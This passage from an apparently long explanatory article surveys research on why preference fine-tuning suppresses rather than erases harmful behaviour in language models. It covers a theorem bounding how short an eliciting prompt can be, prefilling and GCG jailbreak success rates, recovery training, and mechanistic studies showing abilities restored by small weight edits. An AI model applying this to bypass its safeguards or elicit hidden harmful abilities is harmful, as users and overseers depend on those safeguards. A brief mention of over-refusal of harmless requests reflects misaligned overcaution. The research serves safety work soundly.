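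Anyone can split a distribution into two parts, so this premise rules out very little. Two further premises carry more of the argument. The ill-behaved part must stay ill-behaved after any preceding text, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ. The two parts must also remain distinguishable. On text from the ill-behaved part, the KL divergence between their predictions for the next sentence must average more than some positive number *d*, however long the text already is. (Wolf and colleagues write β for *d*, but it has nothing to do with the β of the KL penalty.)

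Under these premises, context can change which part dominates. Someone who picks up an unsigned document from the archive will at first assume that its author is polite, and will change their mind if the evidence against this mounts up. The mixture behaves in the same way. After a text *s*, the odds that the ill-behaved part produced it are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

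and the model's next sentence comes from the ill-behaved part with those odds. A small α makes the starting odds very low, but enough evidence can overcome any starting odds above zero.

### How long the prompt has to be

The main theorem gives a length. For any positive ε, there is a prompt after which the model's average score is below γ + ε, and the number of sentences it needs is at most

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

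From experiments with Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and *d* is between 5 and 20. The logarithms are natural, so α is between about one in 11 trillion and one in 66 million. With ε set to 0.1, the bound is between one and seven sentences.

| | *d* = 20 | *d* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| log(1/α) = 18 | 1.1 sentences | 4.3 sentences |
| log(1/α) = 30 | 1.7 sentences | 6.7 sentences |

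The bound is short because α appears only inside a logarithm. Suppose preference fine-tuning divided α by 22,000, the factor in the earlier example, and left *d* unchanged. The behaviour would become 22,000 times rarer without a prompt, but the guaranteed length would increase by only half a sentence to two sentences. Fine-tuning can therefore make a behaviour much rarer in ordinary use while adding very little protection against a determined user.

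Training may even help such a user in one respect. Wolf and colleagues estimated that *d* was about five times larger for Llama 2 13B after Meta turned it into a chat model. They conjecture that RLHF might make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, which would shorten the prompt needed to bring it out.

Three common defences raise the bound but keep it finite. A fixed instruction to behave well, placed before the user's text, adds an amount proportional to the instruction's length. In the experiments, it delayed the change by about one sentence. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the well-behaved part, so the user must supply more text in total. Generating *n* responses and keeping the best-behaved one adds (log *n*)/*d* sentences, which is less than one and a half for a thousand responses when *d* is at least 5.

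Some software never selects the least likely tokens, which makes certain responses impossible at a given prompt. The theorem still applies, because the bad behaviour is no longer unlikely after the prompt that the theorem describes.

### How far the theorem reaches

Wolf and colleagues estimated *d* from stand-ins, because a language model can't be separated into well-behaved and ill-behaved components. They used Llama 2 13B Chat for the well-behaved component and a copy fine-tuned to show the opposite behaviour for the other. *d* was about 20 for agreeableness and roughly half that for anti-immigration statements. In a separate measurement of how the chat model changed, log(1/α) divided by *d* was about 3 for agreeableness, and the model's behaviour deteriorated after a similar number of sentences.

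That agreement supports the theory for one model from 2023 and two behaviours, both matters of manner or opinion. The researchers also judged each reply by its first sentence alone. One sentence can show that a reply is disagreeable, but a dangerous procedure has to be correct over many sentences, which the experiments did not test. The range of one to seven sentences should not be applied to hazardous knowledge or to current models. The theorem does not depend on these estimates, since it holds for any positive α and *d*.

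The harder objection is that a real model may not be a mixture of the required kind. Wolf and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could tell desired from undesired statements by their representations inside Llama 13B, with an average accuracy of nearly 96% over 100 behaviours. This is evidence that the model represents the difference, but it could do so without containing a part that stays ill-behaved whatever text it is given.

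Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of swearing in each sentence, independently of everything that came before. Swearing has a positive probability at every prompt, but no prompt can make it more likely. The theorem does not apply because the model has no persistently ill-behaved part. Ten swearing sentences in a row would have a probability of one in 10⁶⁰. Softmax always provides a positive probability, but the theorem also requires the behaviour to persist once it has begun.

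Persistence is a reasonable assumption for manner and tone, because models learn from documents that mostly keep the same tone throughout. It is less certain after preference fine-tuning, which could teach a model to return to good behaviour even after a long stretch of bad text. If training achieved this for every possible text, the premise that the ill-behaved part stays ill-behaved would be false, and the theorem's conclusion would no longer follow. The theorem therefore proves that making a persistent bad behaviour rarer is not enough to remove it, however rare it becomes, but does not prove that removal is impossible.

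Models also have a limited context window, the maximum amount of text they can process at once. The theorem guarantees a suitable prompt only if the required length fits inside that window. The window could therefore protect a model in principle, but α would have to be extremely small. With a window of 1,000 sentences and a *d* of 5, the guaranteed prompt would be too long only if α were smaller than about 10⁻²¹⁷⁰.

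Wolf and colleagues show that the theorem also holds under a weaker form of distinguishability, in which *d* shrinks slowly enough as the text grows, but the bound is then longer. If *d* shrank as the inverse square root of the length, the longest estimate in the table would rise from about 7 sentences to about 45, still short compared with a window of 1,000. Because the theorem gives only an upper bound, a shorter prompt might work even where the guaranteed one does not fit. A developer who relied on the window being too short would have to rule out such prompts and also show that α was small enough, and no feasible amount of sampling could show that α was that small.

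## Which behaviours receive a training signal

RLHF also depends on sampling because it is on-policy, meaning the model is trained on responses it has just generated. If the model never generates a harmful answer during training, the reward model never scores one, so RLHF cannot directly penalise such answers.

### How one update works

Once the reward model has scored a response, the algorithm subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward for that prompt, and the difference is the response's advantage. It then changes the weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely. On average, the weights move in the direction

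$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here *A* is the advantage, θ denotes the weights, and the last term is the direction in which changing the weights makes the response *y* more likely.

GRPO, a widely used algorithm, uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt as its baseline. Suppose a model answers a request for a poison recipe four times. Three refusals earn 1 point each and one recipe earns 0, so the average is 0.75. Subtracting the average gives each refusal an advantage of +0.25 and the recipe an advantage of −0.75. If all four answers are refusals or all four are recipes, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect, even though the model most needs correcting when every answer is a recipe.

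With groups of 16, the chance that a group contains both kinds of answer is as follows.

| Share of harmful answers | Groups that contain both kinds |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 50% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 56% |
| 99.9% | 1.6% |

A learned reward model gives finely graded scores, so exact ties are rare in RLHF. But if every answer in the group is a recipe, comparing them can only favour the least bad recipe, or perhaps the best-written one.

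At the other extreme, a model that gives a harmful answer once in a million attempts will give an average of 0.1 harmful answers in a training run of 102,400 attempts, so about nine in ten such runs will contain none.

A behaviour may change without receiving a direct training signal. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1, so making refusals more likely must make other responses less likely. All responses also depend on the same weights, so an update that penalises one harmful answer can make others less likely, including ones the model never produced during training. The extent of these side effects is hard to predict.

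### When every answer is equally bad

Identical rewards are a problem for other methods as well as GRPO. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the average update for a prompt shrinks towards zero as the rewards for the model's responses become more alike, even if those rewards are all low. If all the likely responses are equally bad, making one more likely at the expense of another does not raise the average reward. The paper's upper bound on the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards raised to the power 2/3, and the paper proves a similar bound for PPO.

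Researchers expect the training signal to be weak when developers try to reverse something a model already does. In three of seven text-generation datasets, they found many prompts for which an early language model earned low rewards with almost no variation. Reinforcement learning had little effect on those prompts.

SFT does not have this weakness, because its examples supply a better response whether or not the model would have written one. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after SFT on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all of them. The SFT step before RLHF may therefore matter a good deal for safety. A base model that almost never refuses produces hardly any refusals for RLHF to reward, and a small number of SFT examples can make refusals more common.

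### How much sampling is enough

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured how often a rare behaviour has to succeed before reinforcement learning makes it common. They pretrained small models on 9 million games in which a player must get past obstacles such as a locked chest. The usual tool, a key, works four times in five. In a few games the lock has changed, and only a hammer opens the chest. When the key fails, the cause may be bad luck or a changed lock. If 5% of locks have changed, the chance that the player faces a changed lock is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Switching to the hammer is the better choice once that chance passes 44%.

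Because the researchers had written all the games, they knew what the models had learned before reinforcement learning began. After two failures, the base models gave the hammer a probability of 56%, almost exactly the true chance that the lock had changed. Reinforcement learning raised this to 77%. After a single failure, when it was still too early to switch, reinforcement learning lowered the hammer's probability from 22% to 10%.

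The researchers then made early switching rare in the pretraining games. Most training runs now learned to switch either for all nine tools-and-obstacles rules or for none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some.

Whether a run learned to switch to the hammer could be predicted from the number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. When the expected number of such groups was about 35, the run had an even chance of learning to switch. The chance was one in ten at about 10 groups and nine in ten at about 80. The number of attempts mattered less than how they were divided. With 102,400 attempts in groups of 4 or 16, nine runs in ten learned to switch, but in groups of 256, only one in ten did. A second win in the same group adds little, because the first already points the update towards the hammer.

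When the pretraining games showed the switch in no more than 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. Switching became even rarer during training but did not disappear. Of 20 new runs given four or eight times as many attempts, 15 learned to switch. Another 30 runs that had failed to learn it were trained for longer, and 21 of them then succeeded. Judged by the results of this further training, the first round had only suppressed switching.

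Learning also spread to cases the model had not practised. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the rules, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It seems to have learned a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure. Training could similarly reduce harmful answers that are too rare to sample, if refusing one dangerous request carries over to others. But the nine rules all followed the same pattern, and dangerous requests may have much less in common.

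The figure of 35 groups should not be applied to real assistants. It comes from models with at most 85 million weights in one artificial world, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues describe it as specific to their set-up. They also studied how training makes a rare action common, which is easier in one respect than making a harmful one rare. A rewarded action provides more signal as training makes it more frequent, whereas a penalised action provides less as it becomes rarer. In a toy case with two possible answers and plain gradient updates, reducing the harmful answer from 1% to 0.1% takes nearly ten times as long as reducing it from 10% to 1%.

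Developers can partly compensate for a behaviour's rarity by choosing prompts that provoke it. An answer that appears once in a million ordinary conversations may appear in one of every twenty responses to a hostile prompt, so most groups of 16 responses to that prompt will contain an example to penalise. This works only for behaviours that somebody has thought to provoke.

### Why the first few words change most

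The uneven signal also affects which parts of a response change. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants, Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, with their base models. It measured the KL divergence between each assistant's next-token predictions and its base model's, using harmful answers to 330 dangerous requests. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower for later ones, which shows that safety training had mostly changed how answers begin.

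Changing only the first few words of a response can prevent most harmful answers. Llama 2 Chat began 96% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing the base model to begin with "I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 69% to 16%, and "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced it to 2%. People who write those words usually go on to refuse, and the base model had learned this in pretraining. Training it only to choose such an opening would make it look safe without changing what it would write after a different one.

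Qi and colleagues show how misleading this can be by describing a hypothetical model that never gives a harmful answer unaided, because it never writes the first token, but always completes the answer if someone supplies that token. Real assistants had a less extreme form of the same weakness. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 Chat produced harmful content 42% of the time.

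### A gradient for every token

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) explains this pattern in terms of how much each token affects the harmfulness of the whole response. The paper gives every complete response a harm score between 0 and 1. The expected harm *h*_t is the average score over all the ways the model might continue from the first *t* tokens.

Suppose a model is asked how to break into a house. It begins its answer with "Sure" 10% of the time and with a refusal otherwise. The answer is harmful 90% of the time after "Sure" and never after a refusal. Before the first token, the expected harm is 9%. After it, the expected harm is either 90% or zero, but the average weighted by probability is still 9%. Expected harm is a martingale, meaning that at every token its expected next value equals its present value.

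Young uses it to split the update for a whole response into one part for each position:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\left[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t \mid y_{<t}}\left(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

The covariance measures whether the choice of token *t* affects expected harm. Earlier changes in expected harm are already fixed when the model chooses that token, and later changes average out to zero, so only the change at position *t* can provide a training signal about which token to prefer there. If every possible token leaves expected harm the same, the covariance is zero.

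Young calls the position at which harm is settled the harm horizon and proves that the harm gradient is zero at every position after it. In practice, harm may be only nearly settled. For this case, Young also shows that the gradient at a position is at most proportional to the square root of its "harm information", the average squared change in expected harm there. In the break-in example, the first token accounts for 89% of the variance in harm, so most of the training signal affects the choice of opening.

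Young's conclusion from this, that standard training cannot make safety deep however well developers carry it out, is too strong if harm depends on what the whole response contains. A model that writes "Sure" and then stops itself has not given harmful help, and softmax gives every such recovery a positive probability, so the opening never completely determines whether the response is harmful. Recoveries would also become much more common under the exact KL-regularised optimum. If the reference model recovers from a particular harmful opening once in a thousand times, a one-point reward gap and β = 0.1 would raise that to about 96%.

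Sampling limits which behaviours training can penalise in practice. Qi and colleagues point out that once a model reliably begins with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so training can rarely penalise what it would write after one. Young's formula averages over earlier tokens, so it also gives almost no weight to openings that the model almost never produces.

The positions in a response share the same weights, so training that changes the first words can change later ones by accident. Young proves that such changes after the harm horizon do not correlate with expected harm, and predicts that they will not help a model recover from a harmful opening. The proof does not establish this prediction, because expected harm is constant after the horizon by definition. No change there can correlate with it, even one that does help a model recover from an opening supplied by an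 attacker.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also traced the problem to weak training signals at later positions, where models kept many of their base models' preferences. Extra training on those positions greatly reduced successful attacks on Llama and Qwen models.

### Training a model to recover

A model that never writes a harmful opening during training isn't trained to recover from one, but developers can supply the opening themselves. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on 256 dangerous requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of these training examples, the refusal directly followed the request. In the other half, it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, interrupting the instructions partway through. They also mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own earlier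 answers to preserve its usefulness.

The table shows how often the model continued with harmful content when the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer.

| Harmful tokens supplied | Before recovery training | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Scores on ability tests hardly changed. Recovery training also helped against other attacks, though less completely. For example, GCG searches for a string of characters that, when added to a request, makes a model comply. Its success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same set of requests. The model remained vulnerable to further fine-tuning on harmful examples, so recovery training had not erased its ability to give harmful answers.

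Young's proposed objective gives this kind of training a theoretical basis. It adds a penalty at each position where the model, given a harmful opening from an outside source, fails to choose a "recovery token" such as "Sorry". After the harm horizon, the best solution multiplies the odds of recovery by a fixed factor. If the base model recovers once in 1,000 times, a factor of 1,000 raises the rate to about 50%.

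The guarantee holds only if the base model already has some chance of recovering and the openings used in training cover those an attacker might supply. The smaller the chance of recovering, the larger the penalty must be. Young's solution also treats each position separately, whereas a real network has to handle all of them with one set of weights and may not be able to. Finally, a model could write a recovery token such as "Sorry" and then carry on with the instructions, so a developer would still have to check the rest of the response.

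### Why on-policy training forgets little

A model that learns from its own responses also changes relatively little outside the task it is training on. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 assistant on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either SFT or reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. As the model improved at the new task, its scores on unrelated tests stayed nearly unchanged under reinforcement learning but fell considerably under SFT.

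A model answers a question that has two correct answers, A and B. It gives A 60% of the time, B 30% of the time and a wrong answer 10% of the time. Ideal reinforcement learning removes the wrong answer but keeps A twice as common as B, so the new model gives A 67% of the time and B 33%, with a KL divergence of 0.11 from the original model. SFT on examples that all use B would also remove the wrong answer, but the model would answer B every time, with a divergence of 1.2.

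Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards reaches the fully successful model with the smallest KL divergence from its starting point. In their experiments, the divergence on the new task also predicted well how much a model forgot. They then compared four training methods to find the cause, and the two that used the model's own responses caused less forgetting, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers.

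*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same difference with other models and tasks. The table shows its results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. "Lost elsewhere" is the average fall on the other tests, so a negative number means a slight improvement.

| Training task | SFT: gained | SFT: lost elsewhere | GRPO: gained | GRPO: lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
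| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most of these comparisons. SFT caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training responses at the start of each pass through the data. *Retaining by Doing* therefore agrees with *RL's Razor* that on-policy data is the cause of the reduced forgetting, but reports that the link between KL divergence and forgetting does not always hold. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) likewise found that KL divergence did not fully predict forgetting.

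There is also a theoretical reason to expect old behaviour to survive. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models old and new behaviour as separate clusters of responses. If the training target includes both, on-policy updates can change the new cluster while disturbing the old one by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the distance between them. Forgetting can be larger in practice, however. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that ordinary GRPO caused lasting drops in performance on some prompts, and that training again on earlier successful solutions preserved more of what the model could solve.

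This mechanism applies equally to useful and dangerous abilities. If training on polite conversation leaves a model's arithmetic unchanged because the prompts never call for arithmetic, it will probably leave the model's ability to write malicious software unchanged for the same reason. A developer can include requests for malicious software and penalise the answers, but this trains the model's responses to those requests and does not necessarily change the programming knowledge the answers draw on.

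This is an inference from experiments on useful abilities. The experiments rewarded correct answers, not human preferences, and none tested whether hazardous skills survived. The same property can also help developers. Two of the other tests in *Retaining by Doing* measured safety, so the small average losses suggest that later on-policy training can preserve refusals a model has already learned.

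### What DPO's loss leaves open

DPO avoids the sampling problem because its responses come from a fixed dataset. A developer can include a harmful answer that the model would write only once in a million attempts, and the update will act on it directly. But the loss depends only on the margin, which is how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. It does not determine whether either response becomes more or less likely.

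Suppose both responses start with a probability of 1%. The three outcomes below all have exactly the same loss.

| Outcome | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred rises, rejected falls | 2% | 0.5% |
| Both fall | 0.1% | 0.025% |
| Both rise | 8% | 2% |

In the last row, the model has become twice as likely to write the response that people rejected. If the dataset compared every possible response with every other, the ratios between the responses' probabilities would determine every probability, because the probabilities must add up to 1. A real dataset covers a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so most of the probabilities can still change.

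Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when each outcome occurs. Write *g*_w and *g*_l for the directions in which the weights must move to make the preferred and the rejected response more likely. One small DPO update changes their log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right)$$

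$$\Delta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \approx C\left(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

where *C* is a positive number and the inner product ⟨*g*_w, *g*_l⟩ measures how far the two directions overlap. If the squared lengths of *g*_w and *g*_l are 4 and 1 and the inner product is 1.5, the preferred response changes by 2.5*C* and the rejected one by 0.5*C*, so both become more likely. Responses that share many tokens tend to overlap more. When Yuan and colleagues trained models on pairs of summaries, both probabilities rose in one case and both fell in another, although the margin grew each time.

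Preference training can also be dangerous when it makes both the preferred and the rejected response less likely, because the lost probability goes to other responses, which may be harmful. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained small models to prefer "No" to "Never" as the answer to a single question. In some of them, the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. The researchers then used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because the training moved probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

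When training makes a preferred response less likely, further training may not reverse the drop. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that, in its experiments, 99.63% of the preferred responses that became less likely during the first pass through the data became even less likely in each of the next three passes.

Adding an SFT term to the loss can reduce the problem by keeping the preferred response likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that, with this term, nearly all of the margin between the two responses came from making the rejected response less likely. In the refusal experiment, however, filtering out pairs whose responses had overly similar internal representations prevented the harm more effectively than adding an SFT term.

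Even when DPO makes the rejected response very unlikely, it has penalized only that particular text. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that the loss does not control where the freed probability goes, and that outputs that were already likely can gain it. One of those may be the same harmful answer in different words.

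## What changes inside the network

Whether preference fine-tuning has erased an ability depends on the model's weights. Researchers have compared weights before and after training in studies of toxic language, political slant and refusals.

### Layers, neurons, directions and probes

A language model turns each input token into a list of numbers, 1,024 of them in GPT-2 Medium. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes this list, known as the residual stream, as a shared channel to which every layer adds something. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model compares the list with a vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the closest matches get the highest probabilities.

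The units of an MLP are its neurons. Each has a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*, both made of weights. If *x* is the residual stream, the MLP adds

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

where *f* is a fixed function. The number *m*_i is the neuron's activation, which is large when *x* matches the key. Suppose a neuron's value vector resembles the vector for a swear word. Whenever the text so far matches its key, the neuron makes that swear word more likely.

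A list of 1,024 numbers is also a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, called activation space. A direction in this space can correspond to a concept such as toxicity. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, and is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. To find a direction, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that uses only the model's activations to distinguish, for example, toxic text from harmless text. Barez and colleagues warn that an accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

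### Training GPT-2 not to be toxic

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used about 560,000 labelled internet comments to train a probe on the activations of GPT-2 Medium. The probe recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy. They then looked for neurons whose value vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Several of these vectors made swear words more likely, and others did the same for insults such as "idiots" and "losers". Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's activations made the model's output less toxic.

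The researchers then applied DPO, using Wikipedia sentences as prompts and pairing an ordinary continuation with a toxic one that they generated by steering GPT-2 with the probe. Training levelled off after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity, the toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while the model's ability to predict ordinary text declined only slightly.

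Fine-tuning hardly changed the weights. Every parameter kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value, and the vectors that promote toxic words were essentially unchanged. But the neurons that write those vectors became less active, because small changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, called an offset, that moved it away from the neurons' keys.

The offset came from inactive neurons. Most neurons are inactive on any given token, but in GPT-2 an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation instead of exactly zero. If its activation is −0.05 and training moves its value vector a little in one direction, the neuron adds one-twentieth of that movement to the residual stream in the opposite direction. Each contribution is negligible, but thousands of them together were enough to shift the residual stream away from where it activates the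 toxic neurons.

Lee and colleagues brought the toxicity score back to 0.458 with a small edit to the weights and no further training. The edit could not have taught GPT-2 to write abuse, so the ability must have survived DPO. This is stronger evidence than the similarity of the weights, because if tiny changes can halve a model's toxicity, they might also disable an ability altogether. DPO had not fully removed the behaviour either, since the model still scored 0.208 after DPO.

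### Many small shifts

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of the reduction in toxicity came from lower activations in toxic neurons. They repeated the DPO training on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. Then, in each original model, they set only the activations of chosen neurons to their average values after DPO. If the toxic neurons were responsible, changing them alone should have reproduced most of the reduction.

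| Toxicity score | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Only the four helpful groups changed | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

The 256 most toxic neurons accounted for 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 and only 2.5% in Gemma. (These scores come from a different toxicity classifier than Lee and colleagues used, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.)

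The rest came from small shifts throughout the MLPs. A neuron can reduce toxicity by adding less in the toxic direction or more in the opposite direction. Yang and colleagues divided each kind by whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before training, which gave the four groups in the table. Together, these groups contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, more than half of the total, so it is not surprising that changing all four roughly reproduced the effect of DPO and exceeded it in two models. The other neurons shifted toward toxicity, so the improvement was the difference between two large, opposing sets of changes.

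This corrects Lee and colleagues' explanation but does not overturn their evidence that the ability survived. It also means that an auditor who looked only at the toxic neurons in Gemma would miss nearly everything DPO had done. Yang and colleagues infer that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked", and that a small disturbance anywhere in a network might expose them. That is plausible, but their experiments reproduced the reduction in toxicity and did not test how easily it could be reversed.

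### The wrapper account

Earlier experiments suggested a more compact change. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked whether fine-tuning deletes an old capability, strengthens a different one, or adds a small transformation, which they called a wrapper, to the old one.

The researchers wrote simple programs and compiled them directly into a network's weights, so they knew exactly what the network could do before fine-tuning. One program counted how often a letter occurred in a string. They then fine-tuned the network to count a different letter, using strings in which the difference between the two counts was always the same. For example, if every training string has three more b's than a's, a network that already counts a's can get the right answer by adding three. It will seem to have learned to count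 b's until it is tested on a string with a different gap.

Jain and colleagues found that removing a few weights or neurons from a fine-tuned network could often bring the old behaviour back, and that a simple probe could still recover the answer the original network would have given. When fine-tuning seemed to have destroyed an ability, a little more training on the original kind of data revived it. They found similar results in small networks that had learned their tasks from data, and in language models trained on simple children's stories.

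These experiments used ordinary fine-tuning on toy tasks, not preference fine-tuning, and the old capability was usually of some use for the new task. In refusal training, only part of the old capability is useful. A model needs some knowledge of chemistry to recognise a request for a nerve agent, so training it to refuse favours keeping that knowledge. It can refuse without knowing the later steps of the synthesis, so the wrapper account is less informative about whether knowledge of those steps survives.

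Jain and colleagues usually found the wrapper in a few places, whereas DPO spread its changes across GPT-2. Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, may explain the difference, but they did not test this. The same general pattern may apply to useful skills. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) examined models of up to 7 billion weights trained with GRPO, SFT or DPO to answer from supplied text, and attributed the gains to mechanisms the models already had.

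### Political neutrality in Llama

An assistant can also appear to have no political leanings while still representing them internally. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared the base model Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the assistant Meta made from it. Meta used SFT, DPO and rejection sampling (keeping the best of several responses for further training), but no reinforcement learning.

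Tam used a probe that earlier research had trained on the assistant's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Given one tweet from each party, the probe would score the Republican's higher about 93.5% of the time. Tam then gave both models 84 openings such as "Abortion access in America should be". The base model often continued as an advocate for one side, and its probe scores spanned 1.753. The assistant listed arguments or described the topic neutrally, and its scores spanned about 0.4.

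For more detail, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each set of activations down into a few features from a large dictionary. Five features corresponded to recognisable partisan content, such as attacks on President Biden. They were active on some of the prompts in the base model but on none in the assistant. Tam then added the directions of two of these features to both models' activations as they generated text. With the anti-Biden direction added, the base model called federal diversity programs "a joke", but the assistant still described their official purpose.

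Tam concludes that Meta's training left the partisan structure in place but cut its causal connection to the output. The probe's accuracy on the assistant supports the first claim, because the assistant's activations must still distinguish the parties. The second claim is too strong, because earlier research had reversed the same assistant's stated positions by amplifying the whole partisan direction. Training may have blocked the two narrower routes that Tam tried, but at least one route from partisan representation to partisan text remained open.

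Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Tam reports that adding a feature's direction moved the partisan score by the same amount in both models, and concludes that their representations still responded alike. But that amount follows from vector addition, so it would be the same in any model. The comparison of score ranges is also uncertain, because the probe was trained only on the assistant and, as Tam acknowledges, may not measure partisanship in the base model.

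Even in the assistant, the score measured more than politics. The assistant's average score was on the Republican side, although its text was balanced. Tam traced about two-thirds of this average to a constant that came from the collection of tweets. Much of the rest came from a feature for formal writing with numbered points, a style more common among the Republican tweets. A direction that separates two groups of texts can reflect any difference between them, including layout.

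### Different training, different refusals

Refusing a request is a more specific behavior than avoiding a tone, and how a network refuses depends on how developers trained it. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models with 8 to 9 billion weights to refuse harmful requests. They used SFT, SFT on examples that included reasoning about whether a request was safe, and ORPO, which is similar to DPO but uses no reference model.

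A model's refusal direction is the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. SFT, ORPO and training on reasoning all moved this direction away from the base model's, and the three resulting directions differed. Those from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from training on reasoning.

The researchers also swapped activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts to see which parts of the network affected refusal. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect after ordinary SFT, and it worked against refusal. After training on reasoning, one MLP layer had the largest effect, while after ORPO the effect was spread over several. Qwen relied mainly on MLPs with every training method, so the original model matters as well as the training.

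The methods also had different drawbacks. In Gemma, ORPO cut the rate of harmful answers to disguised requests from 59% to 3%, but the model then refused 32% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, compared with 0.4% for the base model. Training on reasoning kept these refusals below 1% but left the rate of harmful answers at 39%. No method produced refusals that were at once spread across the network, independent of general ability and correctable by small edits.

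The comparison varies the training data as well as the method. The SFT data contained 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 about safety, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts built from the safety data, which may partly explain why ORPO made the models so cautious. Nguyen and colleagues also left out online reinforcement learning, the kind that RLHF uses. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) found that two such methods, PPO and GRPO, changed models' internal activity more than DPO did. So although the close study of GPT-2 shows how DPO can hide an ability, RLHF might alter the network more deeply.

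### Safe and useful behaviour overlap

If fine-tuning stored safety in a separate set of directions, called a subspace, developers could protect those directions during later training, or remove harmful changes without affecting anything else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

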